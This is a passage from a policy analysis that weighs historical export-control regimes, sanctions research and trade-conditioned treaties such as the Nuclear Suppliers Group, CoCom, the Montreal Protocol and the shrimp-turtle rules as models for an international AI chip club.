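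To look for a wider pattern, Gheorghe identified the suppliers of 774 research reactors, 671 power reactors, and 254 enrichment and reprocessing plants. Sales of enrichment and reprocessing plants fell sharply after the suppliers organised. Seven countries acquired nuclear weapons from 1945 to 1974 (2.3 a decade), two from 1975 to 1990 (1.3 a decade), and one from 1991 to 2014 (0.4 a decade).

The timing fits, but ten countries are too few to prove much. The first seven included the United States and the Soviet Union, which no supplier group would have stopped. The Non-Proliferation Treaty took effect only five years before the group began, and the United States put more pressure on would-be nuclear states in the same period. A country that stayed non-nuclear may have lacked a seller, or it may have decided against building a bomb.

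### The Khan network and the value of delay

In the 1970s the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan took designs for centrifuges, the machines that enrich uranium, while working for a Dutch company. Pakistan used them in its own weapons programme, and Khan's network later supplied centrifuge technology to Iran, North Korea and Libya. The network became public in 2003 and 2004, after Western governments intercepted a ship carrying centrifuge parts to Libya. Pakistan blamed rogue individuals, but many experts suspect its government was involved.

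Gheorghe takes the Iranian and North Korean deals as a sign of the group's success, because those countries had to buy from an outsider. That is a reasonable measure of how well members controlled their own sales, but one outside seller can be enough to defeat a group that exists to prevent a catastrophe.

Kemp (2014) argues in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* that nearly every state could build a basic 1960s-style centrifuge without foreign help or any materials that export rules could cover. If so, governments' choices must be a large part of why so few states have nuclear weapons. But Kemp is describing what countries could do, and real programmes have often gone badly. The political scientist Lisa Langdon Koch argued in 2019 that controls mainly frustrate and delay weapons programmes.

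Delaying a nuclear programme can prevent a bomb if the government later changes its mind. Koch's later book, *Nuclear Decisions*, describes the route to a bomb as halting and full of further decisions, according to the Arms Control Association's *July/August 2024 Books of Note*. Suppose a government has a 5% chance each year of abandoning its programme because it gets a new leader, runs short of money or makes peace with a neighbour. A ten-year programme then has a 60% chance of producing a bomb (0.95¹⁰), but if controls stretch it to twenty years, the chance falls to 36%. If the government would never give up, controls only postpone the bomb.

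### Does civilian help spread weapons?

A supplier that rewards restraint with useful technology may also teach the buyer how to build a weapon. In *Spreading Temptation*, Fuhrmann (2009) found that countries with more civilian nuclear cooperation agreements were more likely to seek nuclear weapons and to get them, and that even training scientists seemed to raise the risk.

Four scholars responded to Fuhrmann the following year in Bluth, Kroenig and colleagues' *Correspondence* (2010). Kroenig's own research covers a narrower kind of help, namely bomb designs and enrichment or reprocessing technology. Countries that received it were also more likely to end up with weapons.

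Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, studied the link between weapons programmes and nuclear power stations instead of nuclear agreements. More than twenty countries in Fuhrmann's data had signed agreements about nuclear power but never started building a power reactor. Using data on each country in each year from 1954 to 2000, Miller measured how often countries began a weapons programme the following year.

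| Country's situation that year | Observations | Chance of starting a weapons programme |
|---|---|---|
| No power reactor running | 5,606 | 0.25% |
| Power reactor running | 592 | 0.17% |
| None running or under construction | 5,418 | 0.20% |
| One running or under construction | 780 | 0.51% |

In the last two rows, the risk is more than twice as high with a power programme, but the higher rate reflects only four cases (0.51% of 780). One is Iran, which began its weapons programme after its reactor project had stopped. After Miller accounted for wealth and industry, the estimated effect shrank to 40% higher odds and was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Having enough industry multiplied the odds by about seven. Among countries that started weapons programmes after 1953, four of the nine with power programmes got a bomb, compared with three of the eight without.

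Both studies can be right, since Fuhrmann counted many kinds of help and Miller counted only one. Weapons programmes are also so rare that Miller's test could easily have missed a moderate effect.

Miller suggests that nuclear power stations make a country more able to build a bomb but also give others ways to stop it. The stations attract inspectors and spies, and most need imported fuel. When Miller wrote, 31 countries had nuclear power but only twelve made fuel for the most common type of reactor, and eleven of those twelve belonged to the supplier group. A country caught building a bomb could therefore lose its electricity supply. Rented compute would give an AI supplier similar leverage, but chips that a country already owns would not.

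### What buyers thought of the bargain

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, most countries agreed never to acquire nuclear weapons. In return, they were promised access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the nuclear powers promised to negotiate towards disarmament. More than fifty years later, the nuclear powers still have their weapons, and many of the other countries complain that they got much less than they gave up.

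The right to peaceful technology under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty can include enrichment and reprocessing, but the Nuclear Suppliers Group then agreed not to sell these technologies to newcomers. By the 1990s the group's requirements went beyond the treaty's, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2013), and included limits on how buyers could use their purchases. The countries facing these extra requirements had no vote on them. In 2008 the group exempted India, which had never signed the treaty, from the full inspections it required of others.

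The complaint has some statistical support. In *Taking a Walk on the Supply Side*, Fuhrmann examined more than 2,000 civilian nuclear agreements signed between 1950 and 2000 to find out why suppliers offered help. He found that they mostly had strategic reasons, and he found very little evidence that concern about the spread of weapons guided their choices. A country that accepted every restriction could therefore receive less help than a badly behaved ally.

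The complaint isn't wholly fair, because dozens of countries did get reactors, and non-nuclear states are safer if their neighbours have no nuclear weapons. But the complaint has made the rules harder to extend. A chip club that promised to share the benefits of AI and then sent most of the chips to its founders' allies would probably face the same resentment.

### Missiles that Argentina gave up and North Korea sold

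Seven rich democracies set up the Missile Technology Control Regime in 1987. Members almost always refuse to sell complete missiles that can carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometres or more. Unlike the nuclear rules, the regime isn't part of a wider bargain. The Acronym Institute notes that no treaty bans missiles, so the regime relies entirely on limiting supply.

The Missile Technology Control Regime had an early success with Condor, a ballistic missile that Argentina was developing with Egypt and Iraq. According to NTI, the regime made it harder for Argentina to get money and expertise, but two other causes also contributed. The project's funding arrangement, which included Iraqi money, broke down, and the United States supplied computer and nuclear technology in exchange for Argentina ending the programme, which it did in 1993. The regime members' refusal to sell parts probably made the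 American offer more attractive, but nobody can tell whether Argentina would have stopped without that refusal.

Supporters also credit the regime with helping to end programmes in Brazil, South Africa, South Korea and Taiwan. According to a sceptical article from the Arms Control Association, the embargo was only a contributing factor even in the strongest examples. By contrast, Spector argues in *The Missile Technology Control Regime and Shifting Proliferation Challenges* (2018) that the spread of missiles that can deliver weapons of mass destruction "has been suppressed to a remarkable degree". Spector emphasises how few countries have such missiles, whereas the sceptics are concerned with what kept other countries from having them.

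Membership was itself a reward because it brought easier trade in advanced technology and closer ties with the West, as the Arms Control Association's *Stemming the Spread of Missiles* explains. Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic destroyed old ballistic missiles partly to join. These were easy concessions, since all three wanted to move closer to the West anyway.

The regime did much less about North Korea, which built missiles and sold them or their technology to countries including Iran and Pakistan. Ellis (2001), in *Beyond Nonproliferation*, found that traditional controls might slow such sellers or raise their costs but left their trade largely unaffected. Russia and China were also important suppliers. The old rules also fit newer weapons badly. A speaker in *MTCR Reform*, a discussion at the US think tank CSIS, credits the regime with rolling back some programmes but describes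 missiles and drones as "everywhere".

### CoCom and the Toshiba–Kongsberg sale

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee, was the Western body that kept military and advanced civilian technology from the Soviet Union and its allies. It was more an embargo than a bargain, because the Soviet Union could not get the restrictions lifted by accepting inspections. Its history is useful mainly for showing how allies argue over what to withhold.

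Mastanduno's *Economic Containment* describes a long dispute over whether to hold back the whole Soviet economy, known as economic warfare, or to restrict only goods with military value, known as a strategic embargo. American officials generally wanted the broader restrictions. Their influence was greatest in the early 1950s, when Western Europe relied on American aid. As the allies recovered, they traded more with the East and shortened the list of restricted goods.

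The United States tried economic warfare again in the 1980s. In June 1982 it barred European companies that used American technology from supplying equipment for a Soviet gas pipeline. Britain, France, Italy and West Germany backed their companies in honouring the contracts, and President Reagan lifted the ban in November. The European governments were allied with the United States against the Soviet Union, but they wanted the gas and the orders.

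The most notorious breach also involved a commercial order. In 1981 Toshiba Machine, a Japanese toolmaker, agreed to supply a Soviet shipyard with machines that could cut large propellers precisely enough to make submarines quieter. The Norwegian arms company Kongsberg supplied the computers that controlled them. Toshiba Machine got a Japanese export permit by describing the machines as a simpler model. The authorities found out because an employee of a trading company involved in the sale wrote to CoCom in 1985, after the machines had been delivered.

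The sale was worth about $17 million. American officials thought it would cost their navy billions to regain its advantage, though Soviet submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. Even if the officials exaggerated, the companies had little reason to be careful, because they kept the money and the navies of several countries bore the loss. CoCom couldn't fine either company. Japan tightened its export controls and barred Toshiba Machine from exporting to communist countries for a year. The US Congress later banned the company's products from the American market for three years.

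Nobody can say how far CoCom set back the Soviet Union overall. Soviet computers were well behind Western ones, but central planning and secrecy would have held them back even without an embargo.

### Letting Russia in

CoCom was created to contain the Soviet Union and closed in 1994, after the country had broken up. Its successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, covers conventional weapons and civilian goods with military uses. Wassenaar admitted Russia and dropped the veto that CoCom members had over each other's exports. If one member blocks the sale of a machine tool, another can approve the same sale, although it may have to tell the others.

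Governments hoped that including Russia and China in such arrangements would encourage them to follow the rules. China joined the nuclear group but not Wassenaar. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation now thinks that including Russia gave it access to Western technology, and wants to revive parts of CoCom. Since Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, several members have introduced matching controls on advanced chips and quantum computers on their own, because Russia could block additions to the common list.

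Supplier group members have trouble controlling ordinary components even when they agree on what to control. *Drawing Lessons for Nuclear Export Controls and Safeguards* describes drones used in the Ukraine war that contained foreign-made parts, many of them available on the open market or second-hand. AI chips are scarcer and more expensive than those parts, which makes them easier to track.

### How AI differs

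Withholding AI chips should be easier than withholding nuclear equipment, because far fewer companies make the chips. Chips also go out of date quickly, but a centrifuge built to a 1960s design can still enrich uranium for a bomb.

The speed of AI development also makes control harder. The IAEA has for decades treated 8 kilograms of plutonium as roughly enough for a bomb, but an AI group would have to keep lowering its limits on computation as algorithms improved. The Nuclear Suppliers Group took 17 years to adopt full inspections. A consensus rule like the one France required before joining would seriously handicap a group that had to revise its list every few months.

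Nuclear suppliers could also help a country generate electricity without giving it the means to make a bomb. They supplied reactors and fuel under inspection, and kept enrichment and reprocessing to themselves. The uses of AI chips cannot be separated this way, because the chips that read a hospital's scans can also help train a new model. The nearest equivalent is to sell access to a hosted model and keep the chips, which is one reason several of the proposals include monitored access.

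Stolen model weights are more dangerous than stolen nuclear blueprints because the thief has the finished product and needs only enough chips to run it. Libya had A.Q. Khan's designs and many of his parts but never produced enriched uranium for a bomb.

The politics may also be harder for AI. The United States and the Soviet Union could run the Nuclear Suppliers Group together despite the Cold War because both already had nuclear weapons and neither wanted anyone else to get them. Gheorghe theorizes that such groups work best when one great power dominates and worst when several compete intensely. The United States and China might likewise agree to keep dangerous AI from smaller countries, but that agreement would not restrain the race between them, just as the nuclear group did not limit the superpowers' own arsenals.

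The older groups also knew what they were trying to control. Plutonium is the same material whoever owns it, and engineers can measure a missile's range. Proposed AI treaties differ widely on where regulation should start, and there is no accepted test for a dangerous model. Governments could agree on a list of chips much sooner, since they can measure a chip's speed. Such a list would let them refuse a sale, but they would still have to decide which uses of those chips were safe enough to allow.

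## How often do sanctions change what a government does?

Sanctions cut off trade, money or aid to make a government change its behaviour, whereas supplier groups try to keep a technology away from a government however it behaves. A club that withheld chips from a member until it developed AI safely would be imposing a sanction, so past sanctions give some idea of how often that would work. Published success rates range from under 5% to 56%, largely because researchers count different things.

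### Four counts

In *Economic Sanctions Reconsidered* (2007), Hufbauer, Schott and colleagues studied 174 sanctions cases from 1914 to 2000. They split these into 204 observations because some cases had several targets, goals or phases. They scored each observation from 1 to 4 on how far the sanctioning country achieved its goal, and from 1 to 4 on how much the sanctions contributed. They multiplied the two scores and counted 9 or more as a success. Seventy observations (34%) met this standard, which is fairly lenient, since a 9 can mean that sanctions made a modest contribution to a goal that was only partly achieved.

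In *Why Economic Sanctions Do Not Work*, Pape (1997) re-examined the 40 successes that an earlier study had found among 115 cases, and accepted five of them. He counted a case as a success only if the government conceded a significant part of what was demanded, did so after sanctions were threatened or imposed, and had no more credible reason for conceding. He attributed 18 of the 40 outcomes to military force, foreign-backed coups or the threat of force. In 1925, for example, Greece gave way to the League of Nations after the League had rejected sanctions and chosen a show of naval force. In another eight cases the target made no meaningful concession, six were commercial disputes, and three were impossible to judge.

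Five successes in 115 cases is about 4%. Pape also removed 30 entries that were duplicates or didn't involve sanctions, which raises the rate to 6%. One of the five is South Korea's cancelled reprocessing plant, which was also the best case for the nuclear supplier group. Pape found the reasons for the cancellation "quite unclear" and credited sanctions because there was no firm evidence of another cause.

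Pape's test is useful for a government that wants to know whether sanctions will work alone. It is less suited to judging sanctions that help other kinds of pressure succeed. Hufbauer and colleagues accept that sanctions are often only one part of a campaign. Their third edition, published ten years after Pape's article, still put the success rate at 34%.

*Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* (Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi, 2014) covers a wider range of cases. Its 1,412 cases include 567 in which a government threatened sanctions but never imposed them, and nearly half of the 1,412 are trade disputes. The target gave in, at least partly, in 27% of cases. The success rate is 41% if negotiated settlements also count as successes, and 56% if cases that were still running or had unknown outcomes are also left out.

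The largest collection of sanctions cases is the Global Sanctions Data Base, whose latest release covers 1,794 cases from 1950 to 2025. It records a separate outcome for each goal of a sanction but doesn't include threats of sanctions (Yalcin, Felbermayr and colleagues, 2025, *The Global Sanctions Data Base*). The New York Times (2022), using an earlier release, reported that 35% of goals were completely achieved. Two of the database's compilers warned that judging goals and outcomes is partly subjective.

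| Study | Cases | Threats included? | What counts as success | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hufbauer and colleagues | 204 observations, 1914–2000 | Some | Goal at least partly met, with at least a modest contribution from sanctions | 34% |
| Pape | 115, 1914–1990 | Some | Significant concession with no better explanation | 4% |
| Morgan and colleagues | 1,412, 1945–2005 | Yes | Target gives in at least partly, or also settles | 27% to 56% |
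| Global Sanctions Data Base | 1,794 in latest release, 1950–2025 | No | Goal completely achieved | 35%, from an earlier release |

### Governments that give in early

Morgan and colleagues count 576 successes under their broader definition. Of these, 262 came at the threat stage, so a study of imposed sanctions alone would miss them. Threats of severe costs also work far better than threats of milder ones, according to research cited in *Using the Carrot as the Stick*.

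Some governments give in even earlier, by never doing what would bring sanctions. Suppose 50 governments would like nuclear weapons. Thirty depend on American trade and drop the idea for fear of losing it, while the other 20 go ahead and the United States sanctions them. If two of the 20 then stop, sanctions appear to have worked in 10% of cases, although the policy changed the behaviour of 32 of the 50 governments.

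*The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (Miller, 2014) argues that the threat of sanctions deterred some countries from pursuing nuclear weapons. In the late 1970s, Congress passed laws that made American sanctions a credible threat, and the United States began to use them regularly. Miller expected this to deter countries that relied on the United States for trade or protection, because they had the most to lose. Countries with few such ties would go ahead anyway, so they would be the ones sanctioned.

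Nicholas Miller found that since the late 1970s, sanctions have failed to stop nuclear weapons programmes already under way, but countries that depended on the United States became less likely to start one. Only isolated, inward-looking governments have started programmes in that time. Nearly a dozen countries began programmes between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple did so afterwards, according to *Nicholas Miller*, a 2014 Brown University profile. Miller used statistics on countries worldwide from 1950 to 2000, a new list of American nonproliferation sanctions, and histories of the South Korean and Taiwanese programmes.

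Sanctions usually fail against existing nuclear programmes, but there are exceptions. Miller's 2014 thesis, *Hegemony and nuclear proliferation*, suggests from the histories of Pakistan and Taiwan that a credible threat of sanctions can halt a programme if the country depends on the United States and had underestimated the chance of being sanctioned. Pape counts American pressure on Taiwan in 1976 as a failure because Taiwan went on reprocessing nuclear fuel after promising to stop. Miller looks at whether Taiwan eventually refrained from building a bomb, so the same case can support both studies.

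The Nuclear Suppliers Group could also have reduced the number of new programmes, which is a problem for Miller's explanation because the group started in 1975, only a few years before the sanctions policy took hold. American allies may also feel less need for a bomb. The difference between dependent and isolated countries is better evidence for Miller than the overall decline, because a worldwide shortage of nuclear suppliers wouldn't by itself explain that difference.

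More recent history mostly fits this pattern. The Carnegie Endowment noted in 2023 that the United States hadn't had to sanction a partner's government for pursuing nuclear weapons since India and Pakistan tested theirs in 1998. It also noted active discussion in South Korea about acquiring nuclear weapons, so the threat of sanctions may stop deterring a country that starts to doubt its protector.

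### Smaller demands, friendlier targets

In the third edition of Hufbauer and colleagues' study, sanctions with modest aims, such as freeing a political prisoner, succeeded 51% of the time, compared with 30% for sanctions with other aims. Earlier relations between the country imposing sanctions and its target also made a large difference.

| Aim | Friendly | Neutral | Hostile | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
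| Modest policy change | 50% | 68% | 13% | 51% |
| Regime change or democracy | 46% | 22% | 15% | 31% |
| Stopping a minor military adventure | 20% | 33% | 0% | 21% |
| Weakening a country's military | 50% | 10% | 40% | 31% |
| Other major policy change | 56% | 29% | 0% | 30% |
| All aims | 46% | 33% | 19% | 34% |

Some of these percentages come from only a few cases. Still, the first row suggests that making only a small demand doesn't help much with a hostile government. A friendly government has more trade to lose and worries less that one concession will weaken it in the next dispute. In seven of the nine successes against hostile countries, the side imposing sanctions also used or threatened force.

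The evidence that sanctions succeed more often when their aims are modest is weaker than it looks. In the second edition of Hufbauer and colleagues' study, modest aims succeeded only 33% of the time, while attempts to destabilise a government succeeded 52% of the time. The third edition has many more cases but fewer with modest aims, so they apparently moved some into other categories. Pape's recount offers some independent support for the advantage of modest aims, since three of his five successes concerned issues he calls trivial, such as where Canada put its embassy in Israel.

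The studies also disagree about whether sanctions that do more economic damage succeed more often. Hufbauer and colleagues found that successful sanctions cost the target an average of 3.3% of its national income, compared with 1.6% for failures. They left out the sanctions on Iraq in the 1990s, which were far more severe than any others. Pape found no statistically significant relationship, and pointed out that Iraq lost 48% of its income for more than five years without giving in. In the earlier example, losing access to the club's chips and models cost a country $6 billion a year. For a country with a national income of $400 billion, that would be 1.5%, close to Hufbauer's average for sanctions that failed.

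### When other countries fill the gap

Sanctions are weaker if the target can trade with someone else. Hufbauer and colleagues call a major power that helps the target a "black knight". Sanctions lasted more than 13 years on average when a black knight was involved and less than six years otherwise, although long disputes also give a black knight more time to appear. Early and Cilizoglu (2020) note in *Economic Sanctions in Flux* that researchers have mostly studied why sanctions succeed, and have more recently turned to their design and enforcement.

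Yalcin and colleagues estimate that the sanctions imposed after Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022 cut Russia's trade with the countries imposing them by about 24%, compared with its trade with other countries. They combined the Global Sanctions Data Base with trade figures up to 2023 and used a standard model that predicts trade between two countries from their size and the cost of trading. They also found that Russia's trade with India, China and Turkey grew by more than the usual rerouting of trade would explain. The researchers think this gain might even have outweighed Russia's losses, but they advise caution because wartime trade data are less reliable.

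The effect on trade also varied with the country imposing the sanctions. American and Canadian sanctions cut trade the most, and British and Japanese ones the least. Even within the EU, which adopts sanctions jointly, the effect was much larger for Sweden and Poland than for Malta and Latvia. Members of an AI club could likewise agree on one rule and apply it very differently.

Sanctions seem to work better when governments impose them jointly. By the stricter definition of success in Morgan and colleagues' study, multilateral sanctions succeeded 51% of the time and unilateral ones 31%. Some of that difference could be because governments are more willing to join sanctions they expect to work.

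India, China and Turkey could supply Russia with substitutes for many ordinary goods, but few countries could supply a substitute for Nvidia's chips. China is the obvious alternative supplier for a country excluded from a chip club, but it currently has hardly any chips to spare for export. China has filled gaps in its own supply partly by renting American chips in data centres in Japan and Malaysia.

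### Did chip controls change China?

The United States has restricted advanced chip sales to China since October 2022, but it has never offered to lift the restrictions if China made its AI safer. The restrictions are therefore closer to a strategic embargo, which Pape doesn't count as a sanction because the target can't end it by complying. They provide evidence about whether chip controls delay China and lead it to find substitutes, but almost none about whether China would accept a safety condition in exchange for chips.

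The best evidence that the controls slowed China is that its companies still rent American chips abroad or buy smuggled ones, because Huawei makes far too few chips to replace Nvidia's. China produces about 17% of the world's economic output but has received only about 10% of the AI computing power sold since 2022. That comparison is crude, because American companies might have bought most of the chips even without the controls.

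The shortage has had a smaller effect on Chinese models, and the best are some months behind the leading American ones. Rented chips, better algorithms and answers copied from American models may all have helped Chinese developers keep up. Nobody knows how their models would compare if they had been free to buy Nvidia's best chips, so the controls may still have made a difference.

The best evidence that the controls encouraged self-reliance is that China limited imports of Nvidia's H20 chips after the United States allowed their sale again in July 2025. If China had only wanted as much computing power as possible, it would have bought the chips, but it apparently preferred to reserve customers for its own manufacturers.

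China was already trying to build its own chip industry before the 2022 controls. The controls probably strengthened that ambition by making dependence on American suppliers look dangerous and by giving Chinese chip designers customers they would otherwise have lost to Nvidia. But the United States also restricted the equipment and expertise that Chinese factories needed, which made chips harder to produce. The available figures can't separate this effect from that of the increased demand for Chinese chips.

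The controls have probably denied China a great deal of computing power so far, while weakening the threat of controls later. If Chinese suppliers win most of their home market by 2030, as Morgan Stanley expects, foreign sellers will have little left to withhold. Pape gives an older example of this kind of adjustment. Britain depended more on imported food in each world war than in the Napoleonic Wars, but its ability to cope with blockades grew faster than its dependence.

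The United States also tightened its controls in stages, and took four years to extend them to rented chips. Hufbauer and colleagues advise against gradual pressure because it gives the target time to find other suppliers. In the cases they studied, successful sanctions lasted 4.4 years on average and failed ones 8.4.

### Conditions announced in advance

A safety condition on chips would apply before any dispute began, so the overall success rates are a poor forecast of how many countries would comply. Morgan and colleagues left out most threats of this kind because counting every country that complied as a success would make threats look far more effective than they are. American law, for example, in effect threatens every country with sanctions for sponsoring terrorists or exploding a nuclear device, and most countries never intended to do either.

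An AI club would have the same difficulty measuring its success. Suppose 100 countries want chips. Of these, 70 would require safety tests anyway, 20 require them only to get the chips, and 10 refuse. The club could report 90% compliance, although its condition changed the behaviour of only 20 countries. A researcher who studied only the 10 that were denied chips might conclude that the condition never worked.

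Miller's findings apply better here, because they concern a threat that countries knew about before they decided whether to seek nuclear weapons. They suggest that withholding chips could deter countries that depend on foreign suppliers but would have little effect on a government that has prepared to do without them. However, the United States could threaten to withdraw military protection as well as trade, while a chip club could usually withhold much less. Countries also knew roughly what would count as a nuclear weapons programme. A government can't reliably avoid breaking a safety rule if nobody can say which models are safe, so a requirement to license large training runs would deter better than a general duty to develop AI safely.

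The threat also has to survive changes of government. A review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, cites President Trump's withdrawal from the Iran nuclear deal as a sign of how tempting it is to abandon a commitment made by a president of the other party.

Sanctioning a country that is unlikely to change can still be worthwhile. T. Clifton Morgan, who helped lead the research on threats, told The New York Times that enforcing sanctions can make later threats more credible even when the sanctions fail. A chip club might therefore have to exclude a defiant member mainly to influence the others, even though its chip makers would lose sales and the excluded country would probably not change.

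## When has conditional market access changed practices abroad?

Governments have changed foreign industries' practices by making trade depend on them, mostly when the required practice was cheap and fairly easy to check. A treaty on the ozone layer, an American rule about shrimp nets, and American ratings of foreign aviation regulators set conditions in advance and rewarded countries that met them, so they resemble the proposed AI bargains more than most sanctions do.

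### A treaty that banned trade with outsiders

Chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) are cheap, non-toxic chemicals that manufacturers once used in refrigerators, aerosols, foam and electronics. They also destroy the upper-atmosphere ozone that protects life from ultraviolet radiation. In the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to cut production and use of CFCs. They later tightened the treaty to require rich countries to stop almost completely by the end of 1995 and developing countries by 2010.

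*Article 4* of the Montreal Protocol, published by UNEP, required members to stop buying CFCs from non-members in 1990 and to stop selling CFCs to them in 1993. Members later banned imports from non-members of some products containing CFCs, including refrigerators and car air conditioners. These bans covered only CFCs and products containing them, whereas Nordhaus's tariff would apply to everything non-members sold to members.

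The treaty also gave exporters a reason to encourage their customers to join, as the OECD's *Experience with the Use of Trade Measures in the Montreal Protocol* (1997) explains. The treaty calculated a country's consumption as production plus imports minus exports, but from 1993 countries could no longer subtract exports to non-members. A country that made 100 tonnes and sold 20 of them to a non-member would count as using 100 tonnes instead of 80, so it would have to make deeper cuts at home. Later amendments banned those exports.

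A country could keep trading without joining if it submitted data and the members agreed that it was following the rules. UNEP's *Decision IV/17B* exempted Colombia from the trade restrictions, starting in January 1993 and lasting until it became a member. Poland and Turkey hadn't ratified a 1990 amendment but showed that they had complied in 1993, and the members asked them to submit new data the next year if they wanted to keep their exemption. An AI club could copy this rule and sell chips to a country that refused to join for political reasons but let inspectors verify its safety practices.

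### Why did nearly every country join?

The treaty included the trade bans from the start and gave developing countries ten extra years to comply, yet few of them joined before 1990. India and China wanted money before they would join. They had more than a third of the world's people and fast-growing demand for refrigerators, so their absence could have undone much of what other countries achieved.

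In 1990 the members agreed to create a fund to pay developing countries' extra costs of switching to other chemicals. They set aside $160 million for 1991 to 1993 and another $80 million to cover India and China. Pfluger (2010), in *Why the Montreal Protocol Is Not a Template for Multilateral Environmental Agreements*, concludes that this money and the promise of new technology were the main reasons both countries joined. China also wanted its exporters to stay competitive. India was more reluctant because it blamed rich countries for the damage and feared depending on their chemicals, but it also wanted to avoid trade sanctions.

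South Korea is the best example of the trade ban working. Its own factories supplied 36% of the CFCs it used in 1989 and 52% in 1990, so it could probably have become self-sufficient. It also expected switching to cost much more than the fund would pay. But it exported $13.5 billion worth of electronics in 1989, and the treaty required members to consider banning goods made with CFCs, even if the finished goods contained none. South Korea joined in 1992.

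A year later, the members decided that such a ban wasn't practical. Factories used CFCs to clean circuit boards, and the chemicals left no trace that customs officers could find. The threat of a ban may still have helped persuade South Korea to join, even though nobody could have enforced it. Trager and colleagues propose a similar ban on goods made using AI from uncertified countries. It would have the same weakness, because customs officers can't tell which model helped design a circuit board.

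The OECD says that nobody can separate the effects of the money from those of the bans, but it suggests a plausible sequence in which the fund brought in India and China, leaving so little trade outside the treaty that almost everyone else was better off joining. This is the tipping point in Barrett's account of trade sanctions, except that the members had to pay to reach it.

Statistical studies support both explanations. *The Participation Dilemma* (Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa, 2022) describes research on six treaties, which found that how much a country traded helped predict whether it joined only for the three treaties that restricted trade. It also reports that treaties offering financial help attract more members. *Estimating Strategic Models of International Treaty Formation* (Wagner, 2016) analyses when countries ratified the Montreal Protocol. According to Bellelli, Aftab and Scarpa's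 survey, each country's decision encouraged others, which brought ratification forward by an average of 208 days, and economic ties seem to have mattered most. This effect is modest, and it concerns when countries joined, not whether they would have joined.

A later amendment covers HFCs, which replaced CFCs in many products but warm the climate. The ban on trading HFCs with non-members doesn't start until 2033, yet 173 of the treaty's 198 parties have ratified the amendment, according to UNEP's *The Kigali Amendment* (2026). The fund has approved $172 million for plans in 91 countries. Governments may have ratified because they expected the ban, but by then they had also seen for decades that the fund paid and the substitutes worked.

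Some governments have added promises to protect the ozone layer to their trade agreements. *Strengthening International Environmental Agreements through Trade Policy* (Lundberg, Szmurlo and Abman, 2022) found that after countries signed such agreements, their CFC use fell relative to the Montreal Protocol's limits, compared with countries that signed trade agreements without these promises. It also found faster ratification of later amendments to the Protocol, though the extra effect of the ozone promises was statistically clear in only one of the two methods used.

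### Cheap substitutes and a gas that anyone can measure

Giving up CFCs turned out to be cheap. In 1987, American companies sold a little over $500 million worth of CFCs, and the goods and services that involved them were worth $28 billion. CFCs therefore made up roughly 2% of that value, and a substitute that cost three times as much would have raised the total by about 4%. Some companies saved money. Texas Instruments saved more than $300,000 a year by redesigning its production so that circuit boards needed less cleaning.

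The chemical industry had predicted much higher costs, so AI companies may also be exaggerating when they say safety rules would be ruinous. But the chemical companies could sell a replacement product, and DuPont, the largest American producer, had announced in 1986 that alternatives could be ready within five years. An AI developer that delays a model has nothing comparable to sell in the meantime.

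Cheating on CFCs also leaves evidence in the air. Scientists noticed in the 2010s that emissions of one banned CFC were rising again, and traced much of the increase to eastern China. The episode exposed gaps in the treaty's monitoring, according to the campaign group EIA (2025), but outsiders could discover the violation without entering a factory. A secret training run, by contrast, doesn't release anything into the atmosphere that would identify it.

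### Shrimp nets with an escape hatch

Shrimp boats drag nets that can trap and drown sea turtles. A turtle excluder device, which costs a few hundred dollars, is a grid with an opening that lets nearly all turtles escape while the shrimp pass through into the net. The United States required its own fleet to use these devices, and in 1989 Congress extended the requirement to foreign fleets.

Under that law, Americans can't import wild-caught shrimp from a country unless the US government certifies that country every year. To qualify, a country needs rules and a rate of accidental turtle captures comparable to those of the US, according to the State Department (2026). It can instead qualify if its fishing grounds pose no threat to turtles.

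India, Malaysia, Pakistan and Thailand complained to the World Trade Organization (WTO), which generally forbids members to ban each other's goods but makes exceptions for purposes such as conservation. In 1998 its Appellate Body, the highest WTO tribunal, accepted that protecting turtles could justify a ban, even on shrimp caught far from American waters. But it ruled that the United States had applied its law unfairly:

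- It required other countries to adopt essentially the same programme as its own, whatever their local conditions.
- It turned away shrimp from boats that used the devices if their country wasn't certified.
- It negotiated seriously with countries in the Americas but not with the four that complained.
- It gave some countries three years to adapt and others four months.
- It refused applicants without a hearing or written reasons.

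The United States kept the law but changed how officials applied it. They began to accept other methods that protected turtles as well as the American devices did, and to admit shipments from individual boats that used them. They also tried to negotiate a turtle protection agreement with countries around the Indian Ocean. Malaysia challenged the revised policy and lost in October 2001 (Pruzin 2001). It argued that the United States should have concluded an agreement before restricting imports, but the Appellate Body required only a serious attempt to negotiate one.

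In 2026 the United States certified 42 countries and Hong Kong, according to the Southern Shrimp Alliance's *State Department Makes No Changes to Section 609 Certifications in 2026* (2026). The alliance credits stricter enforcement with improving practices abroad, though it represents American shrimpers and so has an interest in strict enforcement against their foreign competitors. Mexico provides other evidence of an effect. The United States withdrew Mexico's certification in April 2021 because Mexico was no longer protecting turtles well enough, and restored it later that year after Mexico improved its programme.

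Certification shows that a country has adequate rules and enforces them when inspectors visit. It doesn't show how many turtles survive, since a crew can tie the escape hatch shut at sea. The rule also covers only a small market. Americans bought $325.8 million worth of imported wild-caught shrimp in 2025, but most of the shrimp they import is farmed, which the rule doesn't cover. Even so, the United States has extended the approach to other seafood. Since January 2026, foreign fisheries have needed a finding that they protect whales, dolphins and other marine mammals about as well as American fisheries do, according to Fouse's *Background on the Marine Mammal Protection Act Import Provisions and Their Implementation* (2025).

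### Would an AI safety condition survive at the WTO?

If a government banned foreign AI products unless their developers tested them for dangerous abilities, it could defend the ban under the WTO's exception for protecting human life. This exception is stricter than the one for conservation because the ban has to be "necessary", meaning that no less restrictive measure is reasonably available that would protect people equally well. A model that customers use over the internet would probably fall under the WTO's separate agreement on services, which contains a similar exception.

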